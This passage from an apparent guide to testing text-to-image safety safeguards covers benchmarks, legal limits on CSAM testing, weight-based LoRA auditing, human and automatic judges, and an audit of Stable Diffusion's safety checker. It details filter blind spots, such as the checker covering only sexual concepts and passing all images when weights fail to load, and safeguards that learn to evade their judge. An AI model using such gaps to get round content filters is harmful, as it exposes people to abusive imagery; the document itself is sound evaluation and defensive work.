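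Comparison with published work usually still requires I2P. T2I-RiskyPrompt is better for telling two safeguards apart, because more of its prompts produce images that a safeguard should prevent. However, its prompts have been reworded and are more polished than what people actually type. It also includes prompts from older sets, so agreement between its results and I2P's is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sets would be.

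### Harmless stand-ins

Testers can learn much of what they want to know about a safeguard by using a policy that forbids something harmless, such as churches, fire engines or Van Gogh's style.

If churches are the stand-in, some disallowed prompts would use the word "church" and others would only describe one, such as "a wedding beneath a steeple". The risky-looking prompts would ask for castles, mosques and clock towers. The tester first checks that the model draws churches reliably with the safeguard off. With it on, the tester counts the churches that still appear and the castles missing their towers, and checks whether unrelated images, such as bowls of soup, have got worse.

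People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a fire engine, so few of the errors come from the judge. Nobody has to look at anything distressing, and the tester can publish every picture.

Such tests, which are especially common for concept erasure, can show how a safeguard works. If the word "church" no longer produces a church but the steeple prompt does, the safeguard probably acts on the word rather than the visual idea. If pictures of castles also get worse, it removes too much. If a little further training on unrelated pictures brings churches back, the model had kept the ability to draw them.

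But success with one subject doesn't guarantee success with another. Zhang and colleagues tested safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with copyrighted cartoon characters, which are close to a harmless stand-in. With SPEED, a method that edits the model's weights, 85% of the cartoon prompts produced the forbidden content, compared with 83% without it. SPEED did cut the rate from 91% to 20% for political figures and from 74% to 36% for violence, though, so a tester who looked only at the cartoon results would have discarded a method that worked better on other subjects.

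Real harms are also harder to define than churches. A swastika can appear in propaganda or in a history lesson, and a naked body in pornography or a medical textbook. A safeguard may be able to remove a recognisable shape but not to tell these uses apart. Users also try much harder to get around a ban on pornography than they would a ban on pictures of churches.

Some harms come from combining things that are each allowed. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), filtering training data does not fully prevent sexual images of children, because a model can combine its ability to draw children with its ability to draw adult sexual content. A closer stand-in would forbid churches on beaches while allowing churches and beaches separately. Even this would show only whether the safeguard can block a combination of visible things, not how well it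 blocks the harmful combination.

### What the law rules out

A tester may not generate sexual images of children to see whether a filter catches them. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, even attempting this is illegal in the United States, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

An image filter can block an illegal image only after the tester has created it. A prompt filter can stop the request earlier, but where attempting to create such an image is itself unlawful, sending the request to a working generator could still be an offence.

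In the United Kingdom, creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, is already a crime, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce this material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

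In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for this purpose. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. The regulations may provide for conditions on an authorisation, its suspension or withdrawal, fees, and fines for breaching the conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

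Under section 111, even a well-intentioned tester is protected only if regulations are in force and the tester or their organisation is authorised under them.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not taken effect by late August 2026. According to the factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. It matters to researchers who might otherwise download such a model to study it.

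The testing defence can also cover other offences, including possession of extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults, so a tester working on adult nudity has legal limits to consider too. Before running I2P's sexual category, it is sensible to remove every prompt that names a real person or refers to a child, a school or a young age. This lowers the risk of an illegal picture but can't rule it out, given what version 1.4 learned from its training data. The tester should get legal advice before the first run, including on what to do if such a picture appears.

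### Auditing a model without making pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection charity Thorn, developed a way to look for this capability without generating any image. The method works on LoRAs, add-on files that change a model's weights to specialise it in a subject or style. Offenders use them to adapt models such as Stable Diffusion, and trade them easily because the files are small.

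The method, Gaussian probing, attaches the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise with no designed prompt. As the model removes noise, the software records the activity of selected internal layers. It never decodes the result into a picture. It then averages the recordings over all the denoising steps and all the noise samples:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

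Here $\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the internal activity at step $t$. The result is a list of numbers that describes how the LoRA changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier, trained on LoRAs with known content, uses that list to sort new ones.

Reading the weights directly would be simpler, but the researchers found that a classifier can then rely on the size of the weight changes as a shortcut. In a sample from the model-sharing site Civitai, LoRAs for adult content tended to have larger changes than harmless ones. When the researchers rescaled all the LoRAs to the same size, the weight-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

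For the main test, authorised organisations kept control of LoRAs specialised in child sexual abuse material, and the researchers never possessed them. The method identified all 18 of these LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for XL and all 74 for FLUX. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless LoRAs on the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% on FLUX.

WebWire's July 2026 press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reported this as 100% accuracy, but the samples were small. By the Wilson formula, 18 detections out of 18 are compatible with a true rate as low as 82%, and 74 out of 74 with a rate as low as 95%. On a large site, a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless uploads. The paper warns against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

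The method is also narrower than the press release suggests, because it only estimates whether someone trained a LoRA on abuse material. It can't yet show whether an unmodified Stable Diffusion model could produce such images by combining concepts it has already learned, and it doesn't measure whether a filter would catch them. A hosting site could use it to screen uploads, but a developer who wants to measure an image filter's recall still needs an authorised organisation to run the filter on real material and return only the scores.

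Some related methods adjust their inputs to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not adjust their noise inputs this way because the adjusted inputs might lead the model to generate abuse material, and searching for them might legally count as intent to generate it.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) also examines weights, but uses the main directions of a LoRA's changes. Multiplying all the changes by the same number doesn't alter those directions, so it shouldn't prevent detection. The method needs no prompts, pictures or GPU, and it identified the subjects of LoRAs across several datasets and base models.

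### Protecting annotators and restricting data

Legal material can still harm the people who review it. T2I-RiskyPrompt contains 20,792 risky pictures, and building it required people to check pictures and write down what was wrong with them. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that reviewing harmful output can be a substantial psychological burden. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the British government planned an expert group for its testing scheme, whose tasks include supporting researchers' wellbeing and preventing leaks.

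A small team can reduce exposure by letting a program label the clear cases, so that people see only the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. Annotators should be able to refuse a category without giving a reason, work in short sessions and have access to counselling. Showing pictures small, blurred or in greyscale also helps, but it can change the labels. An annotator may mistake blood for mud in greyscale, for example, so the team should record how each annotator saw each picture.

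Releasing the data is harder, because the prompt, seed and settings are usually enough to recreate a picture or something close to it. Withholding the pictures therefore protects very little if the full record is published. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code, scores, labels and harmless prompts, and to give the most harmful prompts and their seeds only to researchers who apply for them.

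Suriyakumar and colleagues went further, withholding the names and locations of the abuse LoRAs and how they got access to them. They said they would delete their adult datasets and the LoRAs trained on them when the paper was published. They also asked anyone who finds a way around the method to report it privately and publish only after a fix. These precautions are easy to justify for this material, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the most important experiment. For nudity or gore, where the law usually allows others to repeat the work, controlled access is the better choice.

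## Judging the images: human labels and automatic judges

The worked examples so far treated the judge's labels as correct. Real judges make mistakes, so a safeguard's measured error rate depends on both its own errors and the judge's. Usually people label a sample of the pictures and a program labels the rest, so a tester needs to know how much to trust each.

### Labels from people

Human labelling starts from a written policy. If the instructions say only "unsafe", annotators have to decide for themselves whether a nude oil painting counts, and they will disagree. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) took its definitions from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator, which had 11 categories, including sexual content, violence, hate, self-harm and deception. Its 12,932 images came from searches of LAION-5B for real-world pictures and Lexica for generated ones.

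Three of the researchers did all the labelling, to avoid exposing anyone else to the pictures. Two of them independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (for example, too blurry to judge). If they disagreed, the third added a label and the majority decided. In a second round, they assigned each unsafe image to a category. Without the "not applicable" images, the set has 10,146 pictures, 4,048 of them unsafe.

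A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a suggestive pose from an explicit sex act. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) used a four-point scale (no, mild, moderate, extreme) for each of five kinds of harm. Annotators considered how graphic the picture was and whether it seemed to promote the content, because a picture documenting a hate incident can contain the same symbols as propaganda. They rated a picture "mild" if its link to the category took some interpretation. Eight people rated 1,500 images from five open models. Each image received at least four votes, which the researchers averaged.

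The scale shows how much the results depend on where the policy sets its threshold. Among 250 images from sexual prompts, 47.6% were at least mildly sexual and 38.4% were at least moderately so. The difference was larger for hate speech, at 46.0% and 27.6%. A tester who records all four levels can recalculate a result for a stricter or looser policy without having anyone review the images again.

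### Measuring agreement

Two annotators will agree on some images by luck, so raw agreement is hard to interpret. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $P_e$ is the share that would match if the annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

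Suppose two people each mark 50 of 100 images unsafe and give the same label to 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each instead marks only 10 images unsafe and they agree on 90, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Kappa is lower even though they agree more often, because two people who each label 90 images safe would agree on most images by chance.

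UnsafeBench reports moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.47. Given the final mix of labels, this means annotators agreed about two thirds of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The kappa covers images the researchers later dropped, so agreement on the remaining ones may differ.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report much higher values: 0.85 for sexual content and for violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. Their annotators rated one kind of harm at a time, in pictures from prompts that mostly asked for something harmful, while Qu and colleagues had to decide whether a search result broke any of 11 rules. The higher values therefore don't mean that Giakoumoglou and colleagues' annotators were more careful. All eight also had a Greek cultural background and may have read some symbols and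 stereotypes in a way that people elsewhere would dispute.

When human labelers disagree about an image, no automatic judge can match them all, so low agreement limits how well any judge can score. It helps to keep every labeler's vote and to report results separately for the images on which all labelers agreed.

### What the automatic judges look for

Q16 is named after a question about offensive material in a standard questionnaire for datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) built it from CLIP by tuning two text embeddings, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate images, on up to 1,506 photographs from SMID, a collection that people had rated for moral content. Q16 gives a new picture the label of the closer embedding. "Inappropriate" therefore means roughly what those raters found morally bad, such as harm or degradation. Qu and colleagues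 concluded that Q16 does not cover sexual content.

Researchers often add NudeNet to fill that gap. It draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the part a label and a confidence score. Its developer, notAI-tech, lists 18 labels, including ones for covered body parts, faces and feet, so researchers have to choose which labels count as nudity and what minimum score to require.

Papers differ in how they use NudeNet. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) counts five labels and uses a threshold of 0.2, which it describes as the default. Xue and colleagues give 0.6 as the default for their version. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds produced many false positives. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts body parts rather than pictures, so one picture can count several times. On I2P, it reports 646 body parts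 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 15 with its safeguard. NudeNet results from two papers are comparable only if the version, labels, threshold and unit all match.

NudeNet also produces both false positives and false negatives. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that it flagged 36 of 118 pictures made with a concept-erasure safeguard, although a stricter procedure found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. Armour, puppets and bare male torsos were among the things that triggered it. The stricter procedure itself missed four of 19 positive cases in a check. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual review of pictures with clear nudity, in which NudeNet missed 12% of the generated pictures and 21% to 25% of those in two other sets.

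*ASCG* (2026) points out that a detector may find nothing in an unrecognisable image, so a safeguard that ruins every image from a sexual prompt can score very well. Papers usually measure image quality on harmless prompts, which would not reveal this problem. Evaluators can catch it by checking whether some of the "safe" images from the sensitive prompts show a recognisable subject.

The dataset behind NudeNet is also a problem. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that its more than 700,000 images include nearly 680 of known or suspected child abuse, or other harmful material involving minors. As with LAION-5B, testers don't need the dataset itself, only the weights of the model trained on it.

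Vision-language models answer written questions about an image in words, so they can consider context. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* uses one as its main judge of nudity and keeps NudeNet only for comparison with older work. But their performance depends on how the question is worded. On UnsafeBench, OpenAI's GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether each image was safe. Adding the policy's definitions raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71.

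Different judges can give very different totals for the same images. *TEA* (2026) compares NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model specialised in safety, on images that FLUX.1-dev generated from one set of adversarial prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. The paper shows some clear false positives from NudeNet, but the gap alone doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

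Moderation services, such as OpenAI's moderation tool and Amazon Rekognition, return a score for each category the provider has chosen. They are convenient, but the provider can update the underlying model, so a tester should save the raw scores and the date.

### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on their labelled images: five conventional ones, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and three based on vision-language models. The table gives F1 scores on sexual content for five of the eight. NSFW Detector and MultiHeaded are both based on CLIP. LAION used NSFW Detector on its own data, and MultiHeaded's developers trained it only on generated images.

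| | Real-world images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The safety checker did well on real photographs but worse on generated images, which it is supposed to filter. MultiHeaded did better on generated images than on photographs, which suggests that training data explain much of the difference.

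The researchers noticed that the generated pictures among those misclassified often had an artistic style or a layout of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features affected detection, they took real photographs that the classifiers had caught, used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings, and separately arranged them in larger and larger grids. Detection generally fell as either change grew stronger. The experiment was small, with 17 original pictures and 153 variations, but it supports the explanation. I2P's prompts also come from Lexica, so Q16 and NudeNet probably have similar trouble with images generated from them.

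Many studies run Q16 and NudeNet together and call a picture unsafe if either flags it. The pair's F1 was 0.665 across the categories it covers, about what a judge would get if a third of its flags were wrong and it missed a third of the unsafe pictures. The pair is therefore a poor basis for claiming that one safeguard beats another by a few percentage points.

Hateful images were especially hard to classify. Q16 missed 31% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless images in that category. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%, so it had the lower F1 (0.423 against 0.533). GPT-4V would still be the better choice for a test meant to find every hateful image, with people reviewing the flags.

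All eight classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4V is several generations old. Newer specialised models have not improved much on GPT-4V's overall F1 of 0.709. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, report 0.722 for their own model on nine of the 11 categories, and 0.473 for Google's ShieldGemma 2. Those are small models, though, and the comparison includes no leading general-purpose model of 2026. The main change is that many newer guard models accept the policy as part of the input.

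### Guard models that read the policy

A guard model is trained to check content for safety. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with three billion parameters that takes a plain-language question about a picture and returns a score. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another that can apply a custom policy and, on request, explain which category a picture violates. This is useful to testers because the annotators and the model can work from the same written rules.

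Giving an automatic judge a written policy only helps if the judge follows it. To test this, Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench from 62 unsafe images, editing each to make a nearly identical harmless version, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the pictures under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that forbade kissing. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model, had an F1 of 84.6 (out of 100) on the benchmark associated with its own training, 43.6 on UnsafeBench and 32.8 on SafeEditBench. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on labelled examples from the most permissive policy alone, it judged every picture safe regardless of the policy it was given.

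*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 265 images, 28 policies and 2,000 image-policy combinations. For instance, a picture of nudity in a medical lesson passes under a medical education policy but fails under a family policy. The paper's policy shift score gives a model credit only when it judges such an image correctly under both policies.

| | F1 | Policy shift score |
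|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (the researchers' model) | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 90.1 | Not reported |

The first two rows show why F1 isn't enough. About half of the combinations should be blocked, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67 and a policy shift score of zero. GuardReasoner's F1 is even lower, and its near-zero shift score means it almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed.

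PolicyShiftGuard's lead is partly due to its familiarity with the policies it was trained on. On other policies, its F1 was 67.0, below Gemini's 74.2, though its shift score was still higher. To produce the correct answers, three vision-language models described each picture, and fixed rules turned the descriptions into labels. Human auditors checked a sample and found 95% of it acceptable.

Before relying on a guard model, a tester can run a small version of this test by writing two policies that differ in one rule, picking a few dozen pictures that the rule affects, and checking whether the model's answers change when they should.

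### Three moderation tools on 1,500 images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their human labels to test OpenAI's moderation tool, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma. The images came from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, and two models that users had retrained, Juggernaut-XL (from Stable Diffusion XL) and AbsoluteReality (from Stable Diffusion 1.5). Each cell gives precision, then recall, with mild content counted as harmful.

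| | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

OpenAI's tool rarely flagged a picture for sexual content by mistake, but it missed more than two thirds of the sexual pictures. Much of this comes from the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every tool. Its AUROC was 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, so it usually gave harmful pictures higher scores than harmless ones, and a lower threshold would catch more of them. No threshold would help with stereotypes, where all three tools did slightly worse than guessing. (OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma had no category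 for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any category.)

Recall also depends on how human labelers are told to treat mild content. When the researchers counted mild content as safe, the recall of OpenAI's tool on sexual content rose from 30.4% to 44.4%, because many of the pictures the tool had missed were borderline.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

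If a judge's errors are known, it seems easy to correct for them. The flagged rate times precision gives the share of pictures that are harmful and flagged. Dividing by recall should then give the share that are harmful:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For OpenAI's tool on sexual content, the factor is 0.982 / 0.304, or 3.23. The table applies it to the tool's flagged rates on sexual prompts, which come from a larger set of pictures, and compares the results with the human labels.

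| Generator | Flagged by the tool | Corrected | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10.6% | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 10.4% | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 10.4% | 33.6% | 66.0% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 32.6% | 105% | 50.0% |
| AbsoluteReality | 45.8% | 148% | 54.0% |

The correction works well for the two official Stable Diffusion models. For FLUX it gives half the figure from human labels, and for the two retrained models it gives more than 100%, which is impossible.

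The tool's recall evidently differs between generators. If its precision is the same for every generator, the human labels imply that it detected about 28% of the sexual images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 15% of those from FLUX and 83% of those from AbsoluteReality. The retrained models may produce more explicit images, which are easier to detect, but the published figures don't show this directly.

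People labelled only 50 of these pictures per generator, so the human rates are rough. The 95% Wilson intervals are 52% to 78% for FLUX, 24% to 50% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 40% to 67% for AbsoluteReality. Even at the most favourable end of each interval, the tool's recall would be about 20% on FLUX and 67% on AbsoluteReality, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

The 30.4% recall comes from all 1,500 pictures, and about a third of the sexual ones came from prompts about something else, such as gore or stereotypes. About half of these were only mildly sexual, compared with a fifth of the sexual pictures from sexual prompts. The tool probably missed a larger share of the pictures from the other prompts, which would make the factor of 3.23 too large for sexual prompts.

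Each generator needs its own sample of human-labelled images, made from the same kind of prompts as the test. Without one, an automatic judge can even rank the generators in the wrong order. On gore prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 57.6% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL as violent and 33.2% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while people found violence in 74% of the XL pictures and 98% of the 3.5 Large pictures.

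With a suitable sample, there is a better formula than the one above. Precision changes with the mix of harmful and harmless pictures, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of harmless pictures that the judge correctly passes:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

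Here $\hat p$ is the flagged rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 800 pictures. In a labelled sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless pictures, it flags 80 of the harmful ones and passes 95 of the harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 33.3%.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. In this example, Lee and colleagues' formula gives 26% to 40%, while an interval that treated the judge as perfect would be 27% to 33%. Labelling more pictures narrows the interval. If most pictures in the test are harmless, labelling extra harmless ones usually helps more than labelling extra harmful ones, because a small error in the false positive rate then has a large effect on the total. With several seeds per prompt, it is again safer to bootstrap over whole prompts, in both the test and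 the labelled sample.

This formula doesn't fix the OpenAI example either, because the problem is the recall figure, which was taken from elsewhere. The tool makes so few false positives that the formula converts the 10.4% for FLUX to about 34%, almost the same as before.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this kind of failure with language models. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the labelled sample. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A correction that used one model's error rates for both could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, and reporting both the values and the difference between them, before trusting a comparison.

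The same advice applies to a single Stable Diffusion model with a safeguard on and off. With an output filter, the judge's errors are the same in both conditions, but a safeguard that changes the pictures may change the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true rate of nudity falls from 50% to 30%, but the remaining nudity is blurred or partial, and the judge's recall falls from 80% to 40%. Ignoring false positives, the judge would flag 40% of the pictures before and 12% after. The safeguard would seem to have removed 70% of the nudity when it actually removed 40%. To avoid this, the labelled sample has to include pictures from both conditions.

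### When the safeguard resembles its judge

Some developers use the same judge to build a safeguard and to test it. The model may then learn to avoid what the judge detects rather than all harmful content. For example, if NudeNet misses nudity in oil paintings, a model trained to lower its NudeNet score could do so by producing nudes as oil paintings.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges this risk. Its safeguard uses NudeNet to steer each picture, and so does its main test. A second classifier, from the company Falcons.ai, gave somewhat different figures but still favoured the new method. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool to reward the model during training and reserves Q16 as an independent check, which produced the same ranking of methods. In *Weeding Out Bad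 Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to decide which starting noise to concentrate on in training. Testing their method with that classifier would raise the same problem.

These checks make it less likely that a method has merely learned to pass one automatic judge. They are weaker when the second judge misses the same kinds of images as the first. Q16 is a doubtful independent check on nudity because it was not designed to detect sexual content.

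Shared blind spots can distort a test even if nobody trained the safeguard with the judge. Both Q16 and the safety checker rely on CLIP, so a picture that CLIP represents poorly may get past both. Suppose that, of 100 harmful pictures, a filter catches 70 and a judge recognises 80. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the filter's, it recognises about 56 of the 70 caught pictures and 24 of the 30 missed ones, and the filter's measured recall is 56 / 80, or 70%, which is correct. If the judge still recognises 80 pictures, but these are all 70 caught ones and only ten of the missed ones, the measured recall rises to 70 / 80, or 87.5%.

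Agreement between two automatic judges can't rule this out. The 2025 guidance paper reports a correlation of 0.943 between violence scores from Q16 and those from GPT-4o, which is another OpenAI model, across various models and settings. The two judges therefore mostly agreed on which settings were safer, but they could still miss the same pictures or both give rates that are too low. Checking for these errors requires human labels, and the most useful pictures to label are a random sample of those that both the safeguard and the judge passed.

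A developer can also bias a test by changing judges after seeing the results. Both *TEA* and *VisualErase* present a stricter judge that makes their own safeguards look much better than NudeNet does. Their objections to NudeNet are reasonable, and both also publish the NudeNet figures. But a lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. On sexual prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 10.4% of FLUX's pictures, while people found sexual content in 66%. It is safer to choose the judge, the threshold and the list of forbidden content before running the safeguard, and to have people label a sample of pictures from each condition without knowing which condition each picture came from.

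## Auditing the image filter that comes with Stable Diffusion

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a good subject for a complete audit because its code and weights are public and outsiders have already found several of its faults. An audit should start with the code, which limits what the filter can detect. The auditor then maps which harms the filter covers, measures how often it blocks harmless images and misses harmful ones, tries other thresholds, and reports the results to the maintainers.

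### Reading the code

The checker compares a picture's CLIP vector, a list of 768 numbers, with stored vectors of sensitive concepts. The code that Hugging Face (2023) published has 17 of these concepts, each with its own threshold. Subtracting the threshold from the cosine similarity gives a score for that concept:

$$s_i = \cos(v, c_i) - t_i + a$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector, $c_i$ is a stored concept, $t_i$ is its threshold, and $a$ is an adjustment that is normally 0. The checker blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is positive.

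Three more stored vectors, the "special care" concepts, control the adjustment. Rando and colleagues found that they represent depictions of children. If a picture's similarity to any of the three exceeds that concept's threshold, $a$ becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A special-care match alone does not block a picture, so an ordinary picture of a child can pass.

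The 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. They are far below the 0.8 in the earlier example about riders because CLIP similarities between real pictures and short texts are much lower than those between that example's invented vectors. Even an adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Suppose two pictures have these similarities to three of the concepts, negative scores on the other 14, and no special-care match:

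| | Threshold | First picture | Score | Second picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.19 | 0.172 | −0.018 | 0.197 | +0.007 |
| Concept B | 0.20 | 0.181 | −0.019 | 0.188 | −0.012 |
| Concept C | 0.21 | 0.204 | −0.006 | 0.176 | −0.034 |

The checker allows the first picture but blocks the second because of concept A alone, although their average similarities are almost the same. If the first picture had also matched a special-care concept, its score for concept C would have risen from −0.006 to +0.004, and the checker would have blocked it too.

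These details are worth checking in the code itself. Rando and colleagues explain the special-care rule correctly in their text, but the pseudocode in their appendix reverses the condition. A filter built from that pseudocode could be stricter with pictures that don't resemble children than with those that do.

The Hugging Face file also contains two versions of the checker that can give different results. The ordinary version rounds each score to three decimals, so a score of 0.0004 becomes zero and the picture passes. The version for models converted to the ONNX file format doesn't round and would block the same picture. Few pictures fall so close to a threshold, but those that do could confuse a tester who repeats a run with converted files.

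A more serious problem is that the checker can run without its real thresholds, which are in the weight file. The code sets every threshold to 1 until that file loads. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a checker without its weights would pass every picture and give no error. Running a picture that the filter is known to flag, as recommended earlier for every session, would reveal the problem.

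### Mapping coverage

The developers published the 17 concepts only as vectors, so anyone could see how the filter compared pictures with them but not what they represented. In October 2022, Rando and colleagues worked out what the vectors stood for and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The filter therefore ignores violence and gore. It also doesn't restrict realistic pictures of real people. The special-care rule only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts, and the researchers found that even violent pictures of children passed the filter.

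An operator can check which parts of its policy the filter covers by listing the policy's categories and writing next to each one the stored concepts that could detect it. For the seven categories of I2P, six would have no matching concept.

The gap also appears in large collections. Friedrich and colleagues ran the checker and LlavaGuard on 7.94 million AI-generated training pictures. The checker flagged 2.43% and LlavaGuard 1.21%, but they flagged mostly different pictures. Since the checker passed 97.9% of the pictures that LlavaGuard rated safe, it must have flagged only about three in ten of those that LlavaGuard rated unsafe. Weapons accounted for 37.5% of LlavaGuard's unsafe pictures and nudity for 27.9%, so the checker's narrow coverage probably explains many of these differences.

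About 85% of the checker's flags fell on pictures that LlavaGuard had rated safe. Coverage can't explain this disagreement in the opposite direction. Some of these pictures may show nudity that LlavaGuard missed, and others may be false positives. Separating the two would require human labels.

### Measuring wrong blocks

In Rando and colleagues' swimsuit test, described earlier, the filter wrongly blocked eight of 15 pictures of Donald Trump and none of the pictures of the four comparison subjects. With only 15 pictures, the rate at which the filter blocks such pictures of Trump is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 30% to 75% by the Wilson interval, or from 27% to 79% by a more cautious "exact" method.

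The paper does not give the number of pictures for each comparison subject. If there were also 15 of each, the interval for each subject's block rate would run from 0% to 20%, and a true rate of one in ten could easily have produced no blocks. But the difference between Trump and any one of the others would still be hard to attribute to chance. If eight blocks fell at random among 30 pictures, 15 of each of two people, all eight would fall on the same person only about once in 455 times.

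The test therefore supports only the claim that changing the person in one harmless request can change how often the filter blocks it. It doesn't give a false positive rate for swimwear, politicians or the filter as a whole. The researchers investigated this prompt because they had already seen the filter block pictures from it, so its block rate is probably much higher than that of a typical harmless prompt. They found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts, which may explain the blocking. A fuller test would choose the people and several kinds of clothing before generating any pictures, then use the same seeds for every person.

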